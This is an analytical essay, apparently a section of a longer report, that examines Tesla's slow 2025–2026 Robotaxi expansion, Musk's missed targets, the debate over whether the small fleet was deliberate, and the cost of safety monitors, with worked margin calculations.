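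Tesla began removing monitors in January 2026, but slowly. David Moss, an enthusiast, reported taking 58 Robotaxis before he got one without an employee. By July, according to CTech, paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles, but only 380,000 of those miles, about 15%, were without a monitor. Lambert remarked in Electrek that Waymo covers 380,000 miles in a day, though at its spring pace Waymo needed only about 16 hours.

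### Why critics thought Tesla would have added cars if it could

Tesla had plenty of cars. 陳, writing for a Taiwanese financial news site, reports that analysts expected Tesla to sell 1.66 million vehicles in 2025. Musk wanted 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and at the forecast rate Tesla would sell that many in less than three hours.

Tesla also had enough customers in Austin to use more cars. A Reuters reporter checked its waiting times there eight times a day for three weeks in April 2026. The Star-Telegram reports that the wait was over 15 minutes about half the time, and that no car was available 27% of the time.

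Musk blamed regulators for the slow rollout, but Texas imposed few rules, and Tesla had not opened in Arizona or Nevada despite getting test permits in both states the year before. California has stricter requirements, and Tesla had not taken the steps needed to offer driverless rides there. Casey Blaine, a Tesla lawyer, told California regulators in November 2025 that the software in the company's Bay Area cars was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Customers booked those cars and the ones in Austin through the same Robotaxi app.

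Cars, customers and permission were all available in Texas, so critics concluded that Tesla's software was holding it back. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Tesla "is clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". He thought the Texas service was mostly a showcase for investors.

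### Musk's targets

Tesla's missed targets matter to the critics' case because its supporters were asking people to trust a forecast. Musk made the best-known prediction in April 2019, that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year. Quartz's *Tesla is racing to a robotaxi future. Waymo is already there* counted perhaps a dozen Tesla robotaxis in the week after the 2025 launch.

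Musk made the promise about half the population on an earnings call in July 2025. Transcripts differ slightly, but MotorBiscuit and Insurance Journal both report that he said "probably" and that the deadline was the end of 2025. Landymore gives the deadline as the end of 2026. Musk also called the promise a goal that depended on regulators. In October he lowered the target to eight to 10 metropolitan areas, and according to EVMagz he expected "no safety drivers in large parts of Austin" by the end of the year.

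Musk gave the target of 500 cars on the All-In podcast, in an episode that Blockchain News dates to October 31, 2025. Teslarati quotes him as saying "probably 500 or more in the greater Austin area" by the end of the year, along with a thousand or more in the Bay Area. At the time, Tesla had roughly 30 cars in Austin and two months to reach the target.

| Date of statement | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
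| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; first paid rides in June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin, with monitors, and the Bay Area, with drivers |
| October 2025 | Eight to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | The same two |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | First passengers without a monitor on January 22, 2026, in a few cars |
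| October 31, 2025 | 500 or more cars in greater Austin by the end of 2025 | About 30 |
| October 31, 2025 | 1,000 or more cars in the Bay Area by the end of 2025 | 158 in about February 2026, all with drivers |
| January 2026 | Dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | Eight unsupervised markets in mid-November |

Tesla missed some of its targets by much more than others. It carried its first passengers without a monitor only three weeks after the deadline, although in just a handful of cars and not across large parts of the city. It had about 6% of the cars it had promised for Austin. It was even further from its promise to serve half the country, because its cars carried passengers in only two metropolitan areas, with human supervision in both.

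Some analysts who advise investors were also disappointed. Garrett Nelson of the research firm CFRA said in June 2026 that a few dozen cars after a year was "well short of even our very bearish outlook". Deutsche Bank objected to the pace but did not share the critics' doubts about Tesla's direction. It named Tesla among its favorite American car stocks in December 2025, and MotorBiscuit reported in January that the bank's analysts thought Tesla had to deliver on its robotaxi promises in 2026. *Deutsche Bank Slashes Tesla Stock Price Target Over Lagging Robotaxi Progress* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that in July the bank's Edison Yu found the robotaxi business growing more slowly than Wall Street had expected. He still recommended buying the shares.

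### Whether a small fleet shows that the technology was not ready

Smith's remark was about Tesla's confidence, and the small fleet is good evidence of how confident Tesla was. The company had far more data on its cars' mistakes than anyone outside it, so its reluctance to add cars probably reflected what it knew about them.

Tesla's small fleet doesn't by itself show that its cars were unsafe. A company might keep its fleet small even if it believes its cars drive as well as people do, because a single bad crash can end a robotaxi business. Insurance Journal gives the example of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. After one of its cars struck and injured a pedestrian in California in 2023, the state suspended its permit, and the business eventually shut down. Tesla also lacked dedicated places to charge and clean a large fleet, and in mid-2026 it was still seeking permits for a 35,000-square-foot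 center near Dallas. The lack of facilities might explain why Tesla didn't have a thousand cars, but it hardly explains why it had only 30.

The fleet was also too small to show whether the software was safe. Koopman noted that Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each traffic death. Ten cars each driving 136 miles a day, about the average for the Austin fleet in the winter of 2025 to 2026, would cover half a million miles a year and take 200 years to reach 100 million. Even a spotless record from a fleet that size would therefore provide almost no evidence of safety, though the lack of such evidence doesn't show that the cars were dangerous.

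Musk's own explanation supports a narrower version of the critics' claim, that until at least the spring of 2026 Tesla's cars were not ready to run in large numbers with little human help. In April 2026 he blamed the slow deployment on "convenience issues". He said the cars were so cautious that they got stuck. One might fail to cross a railroad, freeze at a broken traffic light or keep circling around construction. Smith took the same problems as signs that the technology was not ready. A car that stops too readily may seldom hurt anyone, but it needs a person to get it moving again. The size of the fleet doesn't show whether the cars were less safe than human drivers.

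### What the growth of autumn 2026 changed

Tesla went from 42 registered driverless cars in Texas in late May 2026 to nearly 2,000 in early December. Not all of them carry passengers, but the company has moved beyond the showcase that Smith described in June. If the small fleet was a sign that Tesla lacked confidence in its software, this growth should be a sign that it has gained some. Tesla probably also has 500 cars in Austin by now, about a year later than Musk said it would.

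Investor pressure, as well as confidence in the software, may explain the growth. Tesla's shares fell 25% in the month to late July, when investors wanted proof that the service could expand. A company under that pressure might add cars before they are ready, and Martinez had argued a year earlier that Musk was putting his launch date ahead of the software. Because Tesla had strong commercial reasons to expand in both periods, the smaller fleet was better evidence that the software wasn't ready than the larger fleet is evidence that it is.

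In the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), Koopman warns that a good record so far doesn't prove that robotaxis will be safe in much larger numbers or in new cities. This applies to Waymo too, but Tesla has added cars much faster relative to the miles it has driven.

The claim that Waymo is ahead has held up best as Tesla has grown. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in September 2026 that Tesla had more than 200 unsupervised cars in six cities and Waymo had more than 4,000 in 14. In December, after Tesla had passed Waymo on the Texas registry, Kothari still called Waymo the US leader in paid driverless rides and in the number of cities served.

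Waymo's lead over Tesla in miles driven without an employee aboard is shrinking as a ratio but still growing in miles. In July Waymo had driven about 700 times as many such miles as Tesla. If Waymo kept up its spring pace of 3.9 million miles a week, it had reached about 357 million by December 2, or 36 times Tesla's 10 million. The true ratio is higher if Tesla's total includes supervised trips. Over the same months the gap grew by more than 70 million miles. Tesla drove at most about 1.1 million miles a week in November, so its weekly mileage would have to more than triple before the gap stopped growing.

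## The case that the gap was deliberate and temporary

Tesla's supporters accept that its early fleet was tiny. They argue that the company kept it small on purpose, because one serious crash could have stopped the program, and that it would add cars quickly once the software was good enough. The growth of autumn 2026 fits the claim about adding cars quickly well. The claim that Tesla stayed small on purpose is weaker, because Musk had promised rapid growth for 2025 and Tesla's executives explained their caution most fully after that growth had not happened. The executives also conceded much of what the critics said when they gave the software's reliability as the reason for going slowly.

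### How the argument works

The argument starts from how the press and regulators would react to a crash. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call on July 22, 2026, Musk said that 30,000 to 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that most of those deaths get no press. If a Robotaxi injured even one person, he said, it would be worldwide news and regulators would "immediately clamp down".

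A small fleet lowers the risk of a serious crash by driving less. Suppose the software would cause a serious crash only once in 10 million miles, on average. Forty cars each driving 136 miles a day, about the Austin average in the winter of 2025 to 2026, would cover 2 million miles in a year and have an 18% chance of causing at least one such crash. A thousand cars would cover 50 million miles and would almost certainly cause one. A company that expected much better software within the year would have good reason to wait before expanding, even if its cars already drove well.

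The obvious precedent for the shutdown Musk feared is Cruise, which lost its California permit after one of its cars injured a pedestrian. But regulators do not always react so severely. Gizmodo noted that Waymo had issued a recall in May 2026 over trouble with flooded roads, and Waymo kept adding cars in Texas through the summer and autumn. A recall is less serious than an injury, so Musk's fear was still reasonable, though he probably overstated how certain a shutdown would be.

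Supporters argue that once Tesla's software works, the company can expand much faster than Waymo. Musk called the software "a general solution that works anywhere", according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Waymo, by contrast, prepares for one city at a time. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Waymo's service areas held about 3% of the US population in August 2025, more than eight years after it began testing with passengers in Phoenix. Tesla already mass-produces Model Ys, so software that can drive one without help should be able to drive thousands.

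On this view, the size of the fleet in 2025 predicted very little. Daniel Maguire, an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, said in August of that year that Tesla's scale, data and in-house production put it in a position to dominate the American market. *Tesla Cranks Up Robotaxi Push In Austin* (Sri, 2025) reports an estimate by the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt that the company had perhaps 25 to 30 cars in Austin at the time. Maguire's claim rested on what Tesla could build later, so the small fleet was hardly evidence against it.

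Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, put the same idea in terms of growth rates, telling investors in July that growth had been "literally exponential" but was still in its early part, which made it hard for outsiders to understand. A fleet growing 10% a week doubles about every seven weeks, so 40 cars would become 80 by the end of the second month and more than 5,000 after a year. For much of that time the fleet would look negligible beside Waymo's.

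### What Tesla told investors in July 2026

By the July call, Tesla had run the service for 13 months. Four executives answered when Colin Langan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked why the company still had dozens of cars instead of hundreds, and why it didn't build up Austin or one other city before opening more.

The finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, came closest to answering the question when he said Tesla had problems to fix in operations as well as software, and wanted to sort them out "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner" before deploying many more cars. Elluswamy said running in several cities showed that the software was general and needed little extra work in each place. Lars Moravy, who heads vehicle engineering, said rules differ by city and state, and Tesla was opening cities one at a time to meet them.

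Elluswamy and Moravy explained why Tesla was in many cities, but not why it had so few cars in Austin, where it already had permission. Moravy's answer also shows a limit to the general solution, because software that can drive anywhere still needs approval in each place. Elluswamy added that Tesla preferred to track miles because its robotaxis ran almost continuously, so a few cars could drive many miles. The October figures don't support that very well, since Tesla drove far fewer miles per registered car than Waymo.

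Musk said Tesla was also holding back the Cybercab because it lacked data for the new chassis comparable to what it had from millions of Model 3s and Model Ys. It was driving Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals to collect that data. Elluswamy had said a few minutes earlier that the same AI models would run on the Cybercab and Tesla's existing cars. Both statements can be true if the Cybercab needs only calibration, but moving the software to a new car would still take time, which supporters tend to leave out of their argument.

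Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi’s slow rollout gets explanation from Elon Musk* argued that the company's approach was justified because nobody can put a price on the safety of passengers and pedestrians. *More On Robotaxis*, an August 2026 blog post, replied that Tesla needed to try much harder to avoid harm, and cited the fleet's crash record.

### JPMorgan's account

JPMorgan's view is useful evidence because the bank had recently been negative about Tesla. It raised its rating on Tesla's shares from "underweight" to "neutral" on June 5, 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *JP Morgan upgrades Tesla to ‘neutral’, sees robotics driving long-term growth* (2026), the bank reasoned that autonomous driving and robotics increasingly determined what investors would pay for Tesla, more than near-term earnings did.

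In August, JPMorgan analysts visited Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, and met its management. Their note is the clearest statement that the small fleet was by design. Tesla was deliberately limiting how many Model Ys it added to the service because it was confident it could soon deploy Cybercabs in large numbers, as 许 reports in *关于Robotaxi规模化部署和Optimus机器人上市节奏，这是摩根大通特斯拉工厂的最新调研*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Benzinga's *JPMorgan Says Tesla Is Confident of Scaling Cybercab Operations* (2026) also describes Tesla as prioritizing the Cybercab over a larger Model Y fleet.

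The analysts named version 15 of the Full Self-Driving software, or V15, as the trigger for expansion, and expected the fleet to grow markedly faster from late 2026 or early 2027. They kept their neutral rating and were not promoting the company, but much of the note passes on what Tesla told them. The note is good evidence of Tesla's plan in August 2026, but weaker evidence of why it had only about 30 cars in Austin in December 2025, when the Cybercab had not yet gone into production.

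### Telling restraint from inability

The size of Tesla's driverless fleet doesn't show whether the company chose to keep it small or couldn't safely run more cars. Its service in California helps to distinguish the two. In late May 2026, Tesla had hundreds of cars offering rides in San Francisco with a driver at the wheel, but only a few dozen registered to run without one in Texas. It could evidently find the vehicles and customers for a large fleet, and the main difference between the two services was whether the car had a driver.

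That comparison suggests that the software held the Texas fleet back, and Musk agreed. When a Bank of America analyst asked in July what milestones would lead Tesla to add cars faster, he replied that the "march of nines" was the only real constraint on growth. The phrase refers to adding nines to a reliability figure, each of which cuts failures by a factor of ten. Going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example, cuts them from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

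Tesla held back because its software wasn't reliable enough for a big fleet, which is close to what Bryant Walker Smith and other critics had been saying. Restraint and inability are therefore largely the same explanation. The remaining dispute is over how far the software had to go. Supporters thought it was months from being ready, while the harshest critics thought it might never be ready with cameras alone.

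It would be easier to tell whether Tesla was deliberately holding back if it had published the standard its cars had to meet. Musk said that reliability should ideally be 99.999999%, but he didn't say whether he meant miles, trips or something else. If he meant miles, that would allow one failure per 100 million miles, about the distance Americans drive for each traffic death. Tesla could not demonstrate that level of reliability with a few dozen cars.

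Even to meet a much lower standard, showing that its cars crash less often than the average driver, Tesla would need about 2.1 million miles without a crash. By Tesla's figure, the average driver goes 700,000 miles between crashes, and a fleet must drive three times that distance without a crash for statisticians to be 95% confident that its true crash rate is lower. Tesla had 380,000 unsupervised miles on July 22 and one million on September 3. By then it had already registered about 420 cars in Texas, ten times as many as in late May.

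Tesla therefore began expanding before its unsupervised miles could have proved the software by this test. It had other evidence, including supervised trips and data from owners' cars, and may have found it convincing. But a person was ready to take over on those drives, so they show less about what the software would do alone. The simple version of the supporters' argument, in which a few cars prove the software before the rest follow, doesn't fit what Tesla did very well.

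### Whether Tesla announced its caution beforehand

Tesla launched the service cautiously in June 2025, with few cars, invited riders and a monitor in every car. Those arrangements, taken alone, suggested that the trial would be slow and careful.

Tesla would have had no reason to announce rapid growth if it had decided to stay at about 30 cars until its software improved. Yet a month after the launch, Musk told investors that the service would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and set a target of reaching half the US population. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) reports that Tesla planned to spread quickly to California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida. In the autumn Musk still predicted 500 cars in Austin by the new year, though Gizmodo reports that he soon cut his fleet target to 60.

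The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. In January Tesla told investors that it would open in seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June. The Standard reports that it had opened in only three, Dallas, Houston and Miami, when it announced Tampa and Orlando on the day before the July call. Phoenix and Las Vegas were still not on its list of unsupervised markets in mid-November. *More On Robotaxis* quotes Liam Denning, who noted that investors' questions already showed discomfort about the lack of progress before executives explained the delay on the July call.

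For 2025, Tesla seems to have offered this explanation afterwards. Musk may have been sincerely optimistic in July 2025 and become cautious when the cars needed more help than he had expected. Even so, the restraint would have been a response to a problem rather than the original plan.

The record is better for late 2026, because Tesla's executives made their forecasts before most of the growth happened, so the forecasts can fairly be tested against it. Webull reported in June that Musk had tied any meaningful growth of the fleet to V15 and expected serious volume in late 2026 or early 2027. In July Taneja said the fleet would grow faster as the year went on, and Elluswamy said Tesla would keep up its double-digit weekly growth in unsupervised miles.

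### How well the growth fits the forecast

Tesla's mileage grew faster than it had forecast. Musk told investors in July that miles were growing by more than 10% a week. At exactly 10%, the total of 380,000 unsupervised miles on July 22 would have grown to about 1.3 million by October 21. The actual total had passed 3.3 million by then. As supporters said, anyone who judged the program by its size in spring would have badly underestimated it.

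The number of Teslas on the Texas list grew similarly, by roughly 18% a week from late May to early September and about 12% a week from then to December 4. Most of the cars arrived after September, even though the percentage growth had slowed. This pattern looks more like the exponential growth Elluswamy described than the release of a whole fleet once testing was finished.

V15 is a less convincing explanation for the expansion. Teslarati reported that it began reaching an initial group of owners only in late November. By then, Tesla already had more than 1,500 cars on the Texas list. But Elluswamy said in July that the Robotaxis were running early builds of V15 with 40% of the planned improvements. Those builds may have been good enough to justify expanding, or Tesla may have decided not to wait for the rest.

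The mix of vehicles fits JPMorgan's account for part of the autumn. Between early September and October 21, the number of registered Model Ys hardly changed, and nearly all the growth came from Cybercabs. The number of Model Ys then doubled in three weeks, so Tesla doesn't seem to have been limiting them during that period. The increase does at least suggest that Tesla could add ordinary Model Ys quickly when it wanted to, as supporters had always said.

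The growth was also uneven. In late October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had enlarged its Houston service area with only 34 cars to cover it. Elluswamy had said that the time needed to open a new city would trend toward zero, and Tesla has become quick at opening cities, but that doesn't ensure each city has enough cars. In October, most of the unsupervised driving was still in Austin.

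Supporters argue that if Tesla's software is general, it should eventually let the millions of Teslas that people already own drive without supervision, which would make Tesla's potential fleet far larger than Waymo's. This is their largest claim, and it is still untested. In early December 2026, the version of V15 that Tesla was giving to owners still required a driver to pay attention at all times.

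## Gary Black's argument that safety monitors spoil the economics

Gary Black, managing partner of the investment firm The Future Fund, has complained since May 2025 that people analyze Tesla's robotaxis as if they were already driverless. A robotaxi saves money by eliminating the driver's wage, but a safety monitor must also be paid. At the fares Tesla charged, a car with a monitor almost certainly lost money for every hour it ran, so a bigger fleet would have lost more. Tesla could easily afford such losses on a pilot of 30 cars, and the argument mostly stopped applying in Austin once cars there ran without monitors. It still applies in the San Francisco Bay Area as long as Tesla keeps drivers in its cars there.

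### What Black said about monitors

A month before the Austin launch, Black wrote on X that Tesla's software still needed a driver's attention in most of the country. He said many people nevertheless analyzed it "as if it's already unsupervised" and left out the cost of a driver. Benzinga's *Gary Black Thinks Expectations For Tesla's Robotaxi Launch Are Too High*, which reports the post, quotes no figure from him for that cost. The post is his most direct statement of the economic argument, because his later remarks about monitors are mostly about what the need for them shows about the software.

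On launch day, Black wrote that the service would of course work, because otherwise Musk would not be going ahead, according to Gary Black Tracker (2025), an account that reposts his comments. By August, some Tesla supporters were predicting that Robotaxi would put Uber out of business. Black called this outrageous and pointed out that Tesla still needed a safety driver in every robotaxi. He counted five other companies, including Waymo, that did not need one (Gary Black Tracker, 2025).

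In the autumn he began to treat the removal of the monitors as a signal to investors. On November 12 he wrote that removing them from Tesla's roughly 150 robotaxis would be the next major catalyst for the shares, because it would show that the company was about to expand (Gary Black Tracker, 2025). Benzinga's *Gary Black Outlines Major Catalyst For Tesla Amid FSD Improvements, Robotaxi Expansion* (2025) reports that three weeks later he asked for their removal from "all Robotaxis". The economic argument helps explain why removal would signal expansion, since a company has little reason to add thousands of cars while each one needs its own employee.

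Tesla removed very few monitors at first. Molla, in *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin*, cites observers who thought that two of about 45 cars in Austin had no monitor in January 2026. According to Sri (2026), in *Tesla Won’t Be The Only One To Crack Unsupervised Autonomy*, Black put the number without monitors at eight out of roughly 400 Tesla robotaxis in March. Shaikh (2026), in *Gary Black Thinks Waymo's Ojai, Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Can Compete With Tesla*, reports that when supporters played down the monitors, Black replied that a robotaxi that arrives with one is "by definition supervised".

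Black was still making this argument in July. Benzinga quotes him as saying that people who judged Tesla by its number of cars or cities were "deluding themselves". By the end of August his main objection was that Tesla would have to share the market with several rivals, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism* (2026).

### An extra nine in his test

According to Sri in *Gary Black Pushes Back On Musk’s Autonomy Hype*, Black said in November 2025 that Tesla had to remove the safety drivers and show "99.999% efficacy" before autonomy could be considered solved. He defined that efficacy as one critical disengagement, or urgent takeover by a person, per 10,000 miles.

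The two figures in Black's definition don't match if the success rate is per mile. A rate of 99.999% allows one failure in 100,000 miles, while one failure in 10,000 miles is a rate of 99.99%. The figures don't match per ride either. Waymo drove about 7.8 miles for each paid ride in mid-2026, so one failure in 10,000 miles would be one in about 1,300 rides, or 99.92%. Black probably added a nine by mistake, because he had written 99.99% in June and had named 10,000 miles as the threshold in May.

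Five hundred cars that each drive 136 miles a day, the Austin average in the winter of 2025 to 2026, would have about seven critical disengagements a day at the 10,000-mile standard. The extra nine, which raises the standard to 100,000 miles, would reduce that to about five a week. If one in 100 critical disengagements would end in a crash without a human to intervene, the lower standard means a million miles between crashes, somewhat better than the 700,000 miles Tesla gives for the average driver. If one in 10 would, it means 100,000 miles between crashes, which is far worse.

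Black said investors would probably need to see 10,000 miles per critical disengagement, a threshold he did not derive from a safety standard. He admitted that his data was weak. It came from volunteers driving their own Teslas, not from robotaxis. They recorded about 450 miles per critical disengagement in May 2025 and 449 in August. By November the figure was nearly 4,000 among 1,100 participants using version 14 of the software, or almost 40% of Black's threshold. Black put Waymo and other rivals at 10,000 to 17,000 miles, but companies and volunteers may not count the same events as critical.

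### How a monitor changes the cost of a ride

EVXL's *Elon Musk’s ‘5x Value’ Self-Driving Math Has a Fatal Economic Flaw* (2026) explains how a robotaxi is supposed to make a profit. An Uber with a human driver costs roughly $2 to $3 a mile because the fare pays for the driver's time. If Tesla can charge a similar price without a driver, it keeps what the driver would have earned. EVXL objects that this gain won't last, because competition will push fares down towards the new, lower cost. Tesla doesn't make the gain at all while it pays a monitor to ride in the car.

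A monitored robotaxi can cost more to staff than an ordinary taxi if it has remote monitors as well as one in the car. Former employees told the Miami Herald in June 2026 that Tesla had remote monitors from the launch.

The effect on each car can be written as a formula:

hourly margin = fares per hour − vehicle and running cost per hour − (staff wage per hour ÷ cars per staff member)

The last term is the whole wage with one monitor in each car, and a tenth of the wage with one remote worker for every 10 cars. The formula doesn't include fleet size, so if the margin is negative, adding cars only increases the total loss unless it also raises fares per hour or lowers one of the costs.

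### A worked example

Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives an average Tesla fare of $8.17 in San Francisco, from a study by the price-comparison app Obi. Black's July figures imply that each Tesla without an employee aboard gave 100 rides a week. If each car worked 16 hours a day, the schedule for such cars in Austin that August, it gave about 0.9 rides an hour and, at the San Francisco fare, took in about $7.30 an hour.

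The rest of the example rests on assumptions:

- Fares in Austin match those in San Francisco, and cars with and without monitors are equally busy.
- An employee costs $20 an hour, whether in the car or at a remote desk.
- The car costs $4 an hour to own and run. About $1 of this is the price of a $30,000 car spread over five years of 16-hour days. The other $3 is a guess at electricity, cleaning, insurance and repairs.

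| Staffing | Fares per hour | Vehicle and running cost | Staff cost | Hourly margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor per car | $7.30 | $4.00 | $20.00 | −$16.70 |
| One monitor per car, plus one remote worker per 10 cars | $7.30 | $4.00 | $22.00 | −$18.70 |
| One remote worker per 10 cars | $7.30 | $4.00 | $2.00 | +$1.30 |
| One remote worker per 43 cars | $7.30 | $4.00 | $0.47 | +$2.83 |

At these fares, a car with a monitor would lose money even if it cost nothing to own or run, because $7.30 an hour does not cover a $20 wage. The small profit with one remote worker per 10 cars is much less certain. It falls to 30 cents an hour if staff cost $30 an hour, and it becomes a loss of 70 cents if the car costs $6 an hour instead of $4.

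In this example, 30 monitored cars would lose about $8,000 a day, and 500 would lose about $134,000. Tesla would also have to find enough monitors. A car that runs 16 hours a day needs nearly three full-time monitors, so 30 cars need about 90 and 500 need nearly 1,500.

A monitor also costs far more per year than a car. Sixteen hours a day at $20 an hour comes to about $117,000 a year for each car. Shaikh prices the Cybercab at $30,000 and reports Black's estimates of $75,000 for Waymo's Ojai and $150,000 to $200,000 for its older Jaguar. Even at $200,000, a Jaguar that lasts five years costs $40,000 a year. The monitor alone therefore made a Tesla more expensive to put on the road in 2025 than a Waymo without one.

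Better software doesn't reduce the cost of a safety monitor until the car can operate without one. A car that covers 136 miles in 16 hours averages 8.5 miles an hour, so at 449 miles per critical disengagement, a monitor has to intervene to prevent danger about once every 53 hours, at a cost of about $1,060 in wages each time. At 10,000 miles per critical disengagement, the monitor intervenes once in nearly 1,200 hours, at a cost of about $23,500. The wage cost per intervention is therefore highest just before a company can remove the monitor.

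### How much of the loss comes from low fares

The safety monitor's wage can't be the whole problem, because taxis with human drivers make money. Tesla's low fares matter too. In June 2025 Ben Rose, an analyst at Battle Road Research, estimated that Waymo was approaching $260 million a year in revenue from 250,000 rides a week, according to Invezz's *Waymo vs Tesla's Robotaxi* (2025). That is about $20 a ride, almost two and a half times Tesla's average in San Francisco. The trips may have differed in length, but a summary of tests in Austin, *Austin Tesla Robotaxi Halves Waymo Fare but Suffers Booking Failures*, also found that Tesla charged about half as much as Waymo in May 2026.

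With $20 fares and the same number of rides, a monitored Tesla would lose about $6 an hour instead of nearly $17. If it also gave as many rides as a Waymo, about 20 a day, it would roughly break even with the monitor still in the seat. Black's argument is therefore strongest against the service Tesla actually ran, with its low fares and few rides per car. Tesla could have charged more, but it would then have lost its price advantage while still having longer waits, and would probably have had fewer customers.

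Tesla's fares may not reflect its costs. *Robotaxi Report #4* (Juurikas, 2026) gives the example of a $6.15 fare for 2.25 miles and notes that a company can easily subsidize prices while its fleet is small. That fare comes to $2.73 a mile, within EVXL's range for an Uber with a driver. But a robotaxi also drives empty miles and waits between customers, so it can charge a normal price per mile and still bring in little per hour.

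### Whether the losses mattered to Tesla

A pilot isn't meant to make money. Tesla put monitors in its cars to find the software's mistakes safely, so their wages were in effect part of its development cost. In the worked example, 30 monitored cars lose about $2.9 million in a year. Benzinga reported in August 2026 that Tesla's services division, which includes repairs and charging, had revenue of $4.58 billion in the second quarter, which works out to more than $2.9 million every hour and a half.

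So the monitors can't have hurt Tesla's finances in 2025, and their cost probably doesn't explain why the Austin fleet stayed so small. Tesla paid for many more drivers in the Bay Area, where Juurikas counted about 200 active Teslas in April 2026, all with someone at the wheel. If the company could afford those drivers, it could have afforded more than 30 in Austin.

The losses would matter if the service grew large enough to meet Tesla investors' hopes. At $16.70 an hour, 100,000 monitored cars would lose nearly $10 billion a year, and Tesla would need almost 300,000 safety monitors. Black's argument is sound against the valuations he was objecting to, which assumed a fleet of that scale but left out the cost of the monitors.

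### Remote staff after the monitors leave

Removing monitors saves money only if Tesla doesn't replace them with nearly as many people elsewhere. The first Teslas seen in Austin without monitors in January 2026 were each followed by another Tesla to supervise, according to Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026). This costs more than a monitor because Tesla must pay for a second car as well as its driver. Under the same assumptions as before, the loss would rise from $16.70 to $20.70 an hour.

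A company needs far fewer remote workers if they help only when a car requests it. Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty, so at a wage of $20 an hour, agents would cost 47 cents per car per hour. The actual cost is probably lower because some of the agents work in the Philippines. If each agent handles one car at a time, a car can use no more than about 84 seconds of agent time per hour on average. Waymo could double its remote staff for emergencies such as the San Francisco blackout for less than 50 cents more per car per hour.

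Waymo's real ratio of cars to workers is lower, because a robotaxi company also pays people to clean and charge cars and to recover the ones that get stuck. If it had one such worker on duty for every 10 cars and one remote agent for every 40, it would have one worker for every eight cars, at a cost of $2.50 per car per hour. A car that seldom crashes but often gets stuck, as Musk said Tesla's did in April 2026, could still need many workers.

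Waymo's experience shows that driverless cars don't guarantee a profit. Based on the mid-2026 ride figures and Rose's figure of $20 a ride, each Waymo took in about $17 an hour, averaged over the whole day. Yet Rose did not expect Waymo to be profitable in June 2025, when it had already been running without monitors for years. He thought it needed more cars and more riders. The formula leaves out engineers and other fixed costs, which a larger fleet can spread across more cars, provided each car earns something.

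Tesla has not given outsiders a comparable ratio of remote staff to cars, and there is little other evidence about its remote work. *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversaw its robotaxis. The accusation is unproven, but giving each operator more cars does lower the cost per car and leave less attention for each one. In November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) noted five cases in the latest federal crash reports in which Tesla's remote operators had intervened. Crash reports leave out trips without a crash, so they don't show how much operator time the fleet needs on a normal day.

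The number of cars each remote worker oversees will matter more if fares fall as far as some of Tesla's supporters hope. Tasha Keeney, an analyst at ARK Investment Management, has said that robotaxis could eventually lower the cost of a ride to about 25 cents a mile, according to Sri. At that price, a car averaging 8.5 miles an hour would take in at most $2.13 an hour, even if it always had a passenger. Paying one remote worker $20 an hour for every 10 cars would use up nearly all of that. To cover their costs at such fares, robotaxis would have to be much busier, and each worker would have to oversee far more of them.

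Gizmodo explains that under Musk's plan for privately owned Cybercabs, owners would cover charging, cleaning, insurance and maintenance, while Tesla would take a share of the fares. Tesla would probably still have to pay the remote staff out of that share.

### What remains of the argument in Austin and the Bay Area

Tesla removed monitors from its Austin cars gradually, and removing a few made little difference to the total cost. In the May 2026 summary of tests there, 13% of Tesla trips had no safety driver. If the same share of cars ran without monitors, the average loss in the worked example would fall only from $16.70 an hour to about $14.40. In June the Miami Herald reported that just three of the 25 cars Robotaxi Tracker was then logging still had a monitor, a count that evidently left out the Bay Area.

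Most of Black's argument no longer applies to a car in Austin once it runs with no monitor and no car following it. If one remote worker handles ten cars, replacing the monitor saves $18 an hour per car at the assumed wage, regardless of fares or the price of the car. The remaining profit may be very small. Tesla probably had at least 390 cars in Austin in mid-October, and at a profit of $1.30 an hour each, they would have made about $8,000 a day, roughly what 30 monitored cars had lost. If each remote worker could handle only five cars, the fleet would have lost money.

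Tesla's California service was still supervised in May 2026, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Thinks Uber's 'Operational Leverage' Could Boost Robotaxi Efforts*. In mid-November, Tesla's eight unsupervised markets were all in Texas and Florida, so any rides it still sold in the Bay Area had a driver. Tesla would not meet Black's condition that it remove monitors from all its robotaxis while that service continues.

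Economically, the Bay Area cars are ordinary taxis with low fares, and Tesla pays for both the car and the driver. Juurikas called the workforce unsustainable. If 200 cars ran 16 hours a day, Tesla would need nearly 600 full-time drivers. At the example's fares and wages, it would lose about $53,000 a day, and probably more, because Bay Area wages are higher than Austin's.

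## Whether Tesla's cars drive safely without staff aboard

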